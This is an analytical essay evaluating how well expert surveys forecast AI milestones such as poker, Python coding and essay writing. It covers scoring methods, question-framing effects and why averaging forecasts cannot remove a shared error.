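According to Alexander's dating, AI could already do three of the nine tasks before the 2022 survey began. AI Impacts had kept them on the list to match the 2016 questions. Respondents who gave future dates for these tasks may have missed the news or suspected a trick, but their answers weren't failed forecasts. Alexander anticipates this objection. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and his judges ruled that it could do five more of the tasks. The median forecasts for those five had been between four and ten years away, much the same as for other hard tasks.

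A fairer score would also count the tasks that AI still couldn't do. Alexander says that eight of the nine early tasks had less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If each of the 29 tasks not yet done in mid-2022 had a 10% chance of becoming feasible within a year, about three should have become feasible, and six did. That still suggests respondents expected too little progress, but one system accounted for five of the six, so those five were closer to one surprise than to five.

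The same problem makes the 2016 forecasts look more balanced than they were. Alexander counts six tasks as early and six as late relative to the forecasts, and sees no consistent bias. But 21 of the 32 tasks had 50% dates after 2023, so they could count as early but not as late. All six early tasks were among these 21. Levermore avoids this problem by scoring every task at the same date, whether or not AI could do it by then.

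Alexander also suggests that the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing the typical task moved three years later, half the shift expected if they had repeated the same number of years in both surveys. People who always answer "about six years" will be right if they happen to be asked six years before the event. One good result is therefore not evidence of foresight, although the partial shift suggests respondents weren't relying on habit alone.

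### Decided tasks on the 2023 list

Grace and colleagues kept all 32 tasks on the 2023 list, including those that AI could already do. These four have dated outcomes in Asterisk:

| Task | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2022 | Year AI could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
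| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a high-grade high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

The clearest case is poker, where a program called Pluribus beat human players, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019. All three of Alexander's judges agreed that this met the survey's milestone. The 2016 respondents had correctly predicted the year, but the 2022 respondents thought the milestone was still five years away, although Pluribus had reached it three years earlier.

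Whether AI has completed the Python task depends on what "given" means. The question describes a system given only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort. A language model trained on public code has seen quicksort many times, so it qualifies if "given" covers only the request, but not if it also covers training data. Levermore and Alexander both count the task as done.

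For open-ended questions, the system is supposed to have found its answers on the internet, which ChatGPT couldn't search when it launched. The essay has to get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, but the question doesn't specify whose grades count or whether software that detects AI writing is a plagiarism detector. In February 2023 Levermore judged that AI couldn't yet write such an essay, while Alexander wrote that it could that year. Alexander also marks speech transcription and building 3D scenes from video as done when he scores the 2016 forecasts, but as not done when he scores the 2022 forecasts.

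In 2023, respondents put the 50% date for all four tasks within the next ten years, although AI could already do them according to Alexander's dates. Writing simple Python code has the earliest date of the 39 tasks that Grace and colleagues ranked.

AI has improved at competition mathematics much faster than the 2016 respondents expected. They gave it a 10% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. Grace and colleagues note that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. The Olympiad is a different contest and silver isn't the top medal, so this doesn't show that AI can match the best Putnam entrants, but it makes 2051 look far too late.

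As of October 2026, tasks with later forecast dates can only have been achieved early or not yet achieved. The 2023 forecast gave at least a 50% chance by 2028 to building a payment website, creating a song that could pass as a new one by a particular artist, and fine-tuning a language model. Its 50% dates were 2042 for a machine learning paper, 2045 for publishable theorems and 2050 for a famous unsolved problem.

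The wording will matter for these too, because a scorer would need to know how the proof was produced as well as whether it is correct. For the theorem task, the system must both come up with the theorem and prove it, routinely and without help. For the unsolved problem, one solution is enough, but people must not give the system further input after handing it the list of problems.

### Which form has been nearer the truth

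Grace and colleagues say in their preprint that they don't know which framing is more accurate, and published scoring hasn't settled the question. Levermore left out the fixed-years answers because the earliest date they covered, ten years after the 2016 survey, hadn't arrived.

Levermore tested how the fixed-probabilities dates would have scored if all the waits had been longer or shorter. Making the waits 1.5 times as long worsens the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.27 (0.26 in his summary), and shortening them by the same factor worsens it to 0.29. This seems to favour the fixed-probabilities dates over later ones. But he says he rounded chances below 10% up to 10%, and applying that rule to his table gives only 0.24 for the longer waits and 0.25 for the shorter ones. If he had judged two tasks in the 50–89% row feasible instead of three, the longer waits would have scored almost as well as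 the originals.

Individual successes are also a poor guide, because tasks achieved early favour whichever form of the question gives earlier dates. Comparing the forms on finished tasks is therefore another case of scoring too early. The fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance that AI would group unfamiliar images by 2020 or 2021, and Alexander dates the achievement to 2021. The fixed-years group gave only a 50% chance by 2026. AI also managed the history essay when the fixed-probabilities group expected, 13 years before the date to which the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance.

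The ten-year date passed in 2026, so we can now compare the two forms on all 32 tasks. Interpolating between the fixed-probabilities medians implies that AI should be able to do 18 or 19 of the tasks by that date. But the two forms mostly agreed about the 50% dates, so tasks with a 50% chance at ten years won't distinguish them well.

Tasks with high probabilities are more useful, because answers to the two forms differ more on when a task becomes nearly certain. Nine tasks had at least a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years, according to the fixed-probabilities medians. Levermore judged four of them feasible in 2023. The other five were phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. If at least three of these were still infeasible in mid-2026, that would be good evidence that the 90% dates were too early, as one would expect from the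 laboratory research on overconfidence.

Even then, a scorer would have to decide what a lab could have done if it had tried. A lab with no interest in Angry Birds may never show that it can win, so public results could make the forecasts look too early when they weren't.

The first two dates on the 2019 fixed-years form in *Forecasting AI Progress* have also passed. Scoring the forecasts would probably not show which of the two forms was more accurate, because the groups were small and both forms gave similar answers that year.

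### When averaging helps

Grace and colleagues concede that the framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of their forecasts. If a seemingly unimportant change affects the answers a lot, they write, even the aggregate answer to a particular question may not be an accurate guide. They add that when respondents give very different dates, only a few can be close to the truth. They also note that averages of many noisy predictions have still been fairly accurate in other settings, but they leave open how informative these forecasts are.

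Averaging helps when people make independent errors. If one researcher expects too much of robotics and another too little, their errors partly cancel. It doesn't help when the wording pushes everyone in the same direction. If *b* is the error everyone shares, σ² is the variance of the individual errors and *n* is the number of people, the expected squared error of the average is

*b*² + σ² / *n*

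Adding respondents reduces the second term, the variance divided by the number of respondents, but not the first, *b*², which is the square of the error they share. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, even-chance dates for HLMI on one form have a variance of about 0.90. Results from the two forms differ by a factor of two. If the truth lies halfway between them on that scale, each form has a shared error of about 0.35, so *b*² is 0.12. If all the disagreement among respondents is independent error, the two terms are about equal with eight respondents. With 860, the second term is only 0.001, but the shared error still makes the average wrong by a factor of 1.4.

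In this example, combining the two forms would remove the shared error only because the truth lies halfway between them. The pooled 2023 waits were 24 years for the tasks question and 93 years for the occupations question. If both questions describe the same event, at least one of those waits must be wrong by a factor of almost two, however many people answered.

Respondents can also share an error unrelated to wording. In 2022 they all answered before ChatGPT came out. Surveying ten times as many of them would have made the median waits more precise but not much closer to three months.
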